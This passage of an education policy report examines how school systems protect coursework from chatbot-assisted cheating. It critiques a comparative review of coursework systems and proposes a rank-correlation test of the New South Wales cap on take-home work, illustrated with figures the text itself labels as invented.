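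This was a reasonable way to find ideas that Scotland could use, but a poor way to find out which policies work, because Mackinnon selected the systems by their features and not by their results. Choosing only overseas systems that welcomed AI also left out places with a stricter approach, so the review could not have shown whether any of those places protected coursework better.

Mackinnon then compared the systems against eight features that researchers had proposed for assessment in the age of AI. These include marking the process as well as the finished piece, asking students to reflect on their work, linking written tasks to spoken ones, and supervising part of the writing. In Mackinnon's table, the new Welsh GCSE has most of these features and England's English GCSE, which has no coursework, has none.

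The review's main conclusion is that coursework in writing can survive AI and that keeping it is "vital", because it tests a combination of skills that exams can't. Mackinnon also found that some systems were tightening supervision, while others were redesigning tasks so that students have less use for a chatbot. Neither approach is foolproof, in Mackinnon's view, and many of the changes had causes other than AI.

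The seven systems offered no figures for misuse that the review could compare, so none of this rests on them. The closest evidence of a result was that Norwegian teachers seemed to have accepted the ban on prepared notes. A table of features can show that Wales links its tasks, but not whether this reduces cheating.

The case for keeping coursework therefore depends on its educational value, which is a good but separate argument. If half of the students in a country had a chatbot write their portfolios, the portfolios would no longer show the skills that Mackinnon wants to protect. The review can't establish whether the share is closer to 50% or 2%.

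Mackinnon is more careful about transferring policies than most of the American documents were. Mackinnon warns in the review that portfolios work in British Columbia partly because teachers there have used them for decades, from the earliest years of school. A country that adopted portfolios only for the final two years would copy the most visible part of the system, but would still have to train teachers, change lessons and find the time.

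### Why the differences prove so little

Many authorities have responded in different ways, but several obstacles make it hard to compare them and see which did best. Collecting more data would remove only the first of these obstacles.

Authorities don't measure the same outcome. New South Wales and England count different cases of cheating, and American districts mostly publish nothing. British Columbia has shown that a common measure is possible for reading, by linking its own English assessments to the OECD's scale. But that scale relies on supervised tests of how well students read, and no such scale exists for how much of their coursework they wrote themselves.

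Authorities also choose their own policies, usually in response to a problem. For example, if 30% of essays in one district and 10% in another involve misuse, the first might block AI tools and see its rate fall to 24%, while the second does nothing and stays at 10%. Someone comparing them a year later would find more than twice as much misuse in the district with the block, even though the block reduced misuse there by a fifth. A comparison could also make a policy look more effective than it is, if the districts that act have the most determined teachers, whose students would have cheated less anyway.

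Finally, other things changed along with the rules between 2023 and 2026. Chatbots became much better at writing essays, search engines began to answer questions directly, and most American states restricted phones in school. New York's 2023 block on ChatGPT and its 2026 moratorium also targeted different technologies. If misuse rose in a place that had just changed its rules, the new rules might have failed or might have prevented an even larger rise.

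Australian states split over blocking ChatGPT in 2023, which would have allowed a better comparison if anyone had measured misuse. The New South Wales cap offers another chance, and this time the authority already holds much of the data needed.

### A better test of the New South Wales cap

NESA has each student's school mark and exam mark for every HSC course with an exam, because it needs both to adjust the school marks. Students who gain from using a chatbot on take-home work should rank higher in their school's marks than in the exam. If many students do this, the two rankings will agree less, and if the cap stops them, the agreement should improve.

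Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the agreement:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of students in the group and d is the difference between a student's two ranks. ρ is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The five history students from the example of NESA's adjustment finished the exam in the same order as their honest school marks, so their ρ is 1. If Dan, who should be fourth, used a chatbot on take-home work and overtook Ben and Chloe, he would move up two places and they would each move down one. The sum of d² would be 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so ρ would be 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Under the cap, Dan's extra 4.8 marks would not be enough to overtake anyone, and ρ would remain 1.

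Coursework and exam results never agree perfectly in real classes, even when everyone is honest, because some students are better at coursework than exams. Changes in ρ therefore matter much more than its level. NESA could calculate ρ for each school's group in each course, average the results for the state, and compare the years before and after the cap.

It would also need a second state, to allow for changes that affected all of Australia, such as better chatbots. Western Australia is a good candidate because school marks and an external exam each count for half of the result in its university-entrance courses. The comparison works only if that state leaves its own rules on take-home work alone in the meantime. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

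| Average ρ | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Comparison state | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Agreement in New South Wales rises by 0.05 after the cap. It rises by 0.01 in the other state, which introduced no cap, so the estimated effect of the cap is the difference, 0.04.

The 2022 column is included because students who took the HSC that year finished their exams before ChatGPT came out. In this example, agreement falls in both states between 2022 and 2026, as one would expect if students increasingly used chatbots for take-home work. The pandemic had disrupted schooling shortly before 2022, so it would be wise to include 2019 as well. Several earlier years would also show how much the gap between the two states normally moves, and if it often shifts by 0.04 for no apparent reason, the estimate means very little.

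Chance variation within classes is a smaller problem. For a class of 20, the random error in ρ is at most about 0.23. That is far too large for judging a single school, but averaging over 2,000 such classes reduces it to about 0.005.

A more serious difficulty is that agreement could rise even if nobody had been cheating. Schools may replace take-home essays with practice exams, whose marks resemble those from real exams. The cap would then have made school assessment less varied, but the higher ρ would look like a success.

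The earlier years help separate the two explanations. If the cap mainly removed misuse, agreement should have fallen after 2022 and then recovered to roughly its old level. If schools mainly switched to practice exams, agreement could rise well above its 2022 level. NESA could also ask each school how much take-home work it set before the cap and what replaced it. A rise in agreement at schools that switched to in-class talks or projects would be much stronger evidence that misuse fell than a rise at schools that switched to exams.

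NESA gave schools more freedom over tasks in 2025, so some of them may have started to set more or fewer exam-style tasks before the cap existed. An analysis that treated 2022 to 2026 as one period would wrongly attribute part of that change to AI.

The method would also miss some misuse. If every student in a class gained equally from a chatbot, their order would stay the same and so would ρ. Both would also stay the same if a student gained a few marks without passing anyone, as Dan does under the cap. A finding of no change would therefore show only that chatbot use had little effect on students' ranking, not that they had stopped using chatbots. Comparing marks as well as ranks would catch some of the smaller gains that ρ misses.

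NESA could get stronger evidence from the extra advice for particular subjects that its board will consider from 2028. If it first tightened the rules in a few randomly chosen subjects, it could compare them with the rest without involving another state. NESA adjusts marks separately in each course, so students in one subject would not lose marks because students in another worked under different rules.

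The 2019 to 2026 part of the comparison doesn't depend on the cap, so the two states could run it as soon as the 2026 results are out. It would give the first estimate from official marks of whether take-home work has become a worse guide to exam performance since ChatGPT was released. England's exam boards could run a similar check on A-level history and English.
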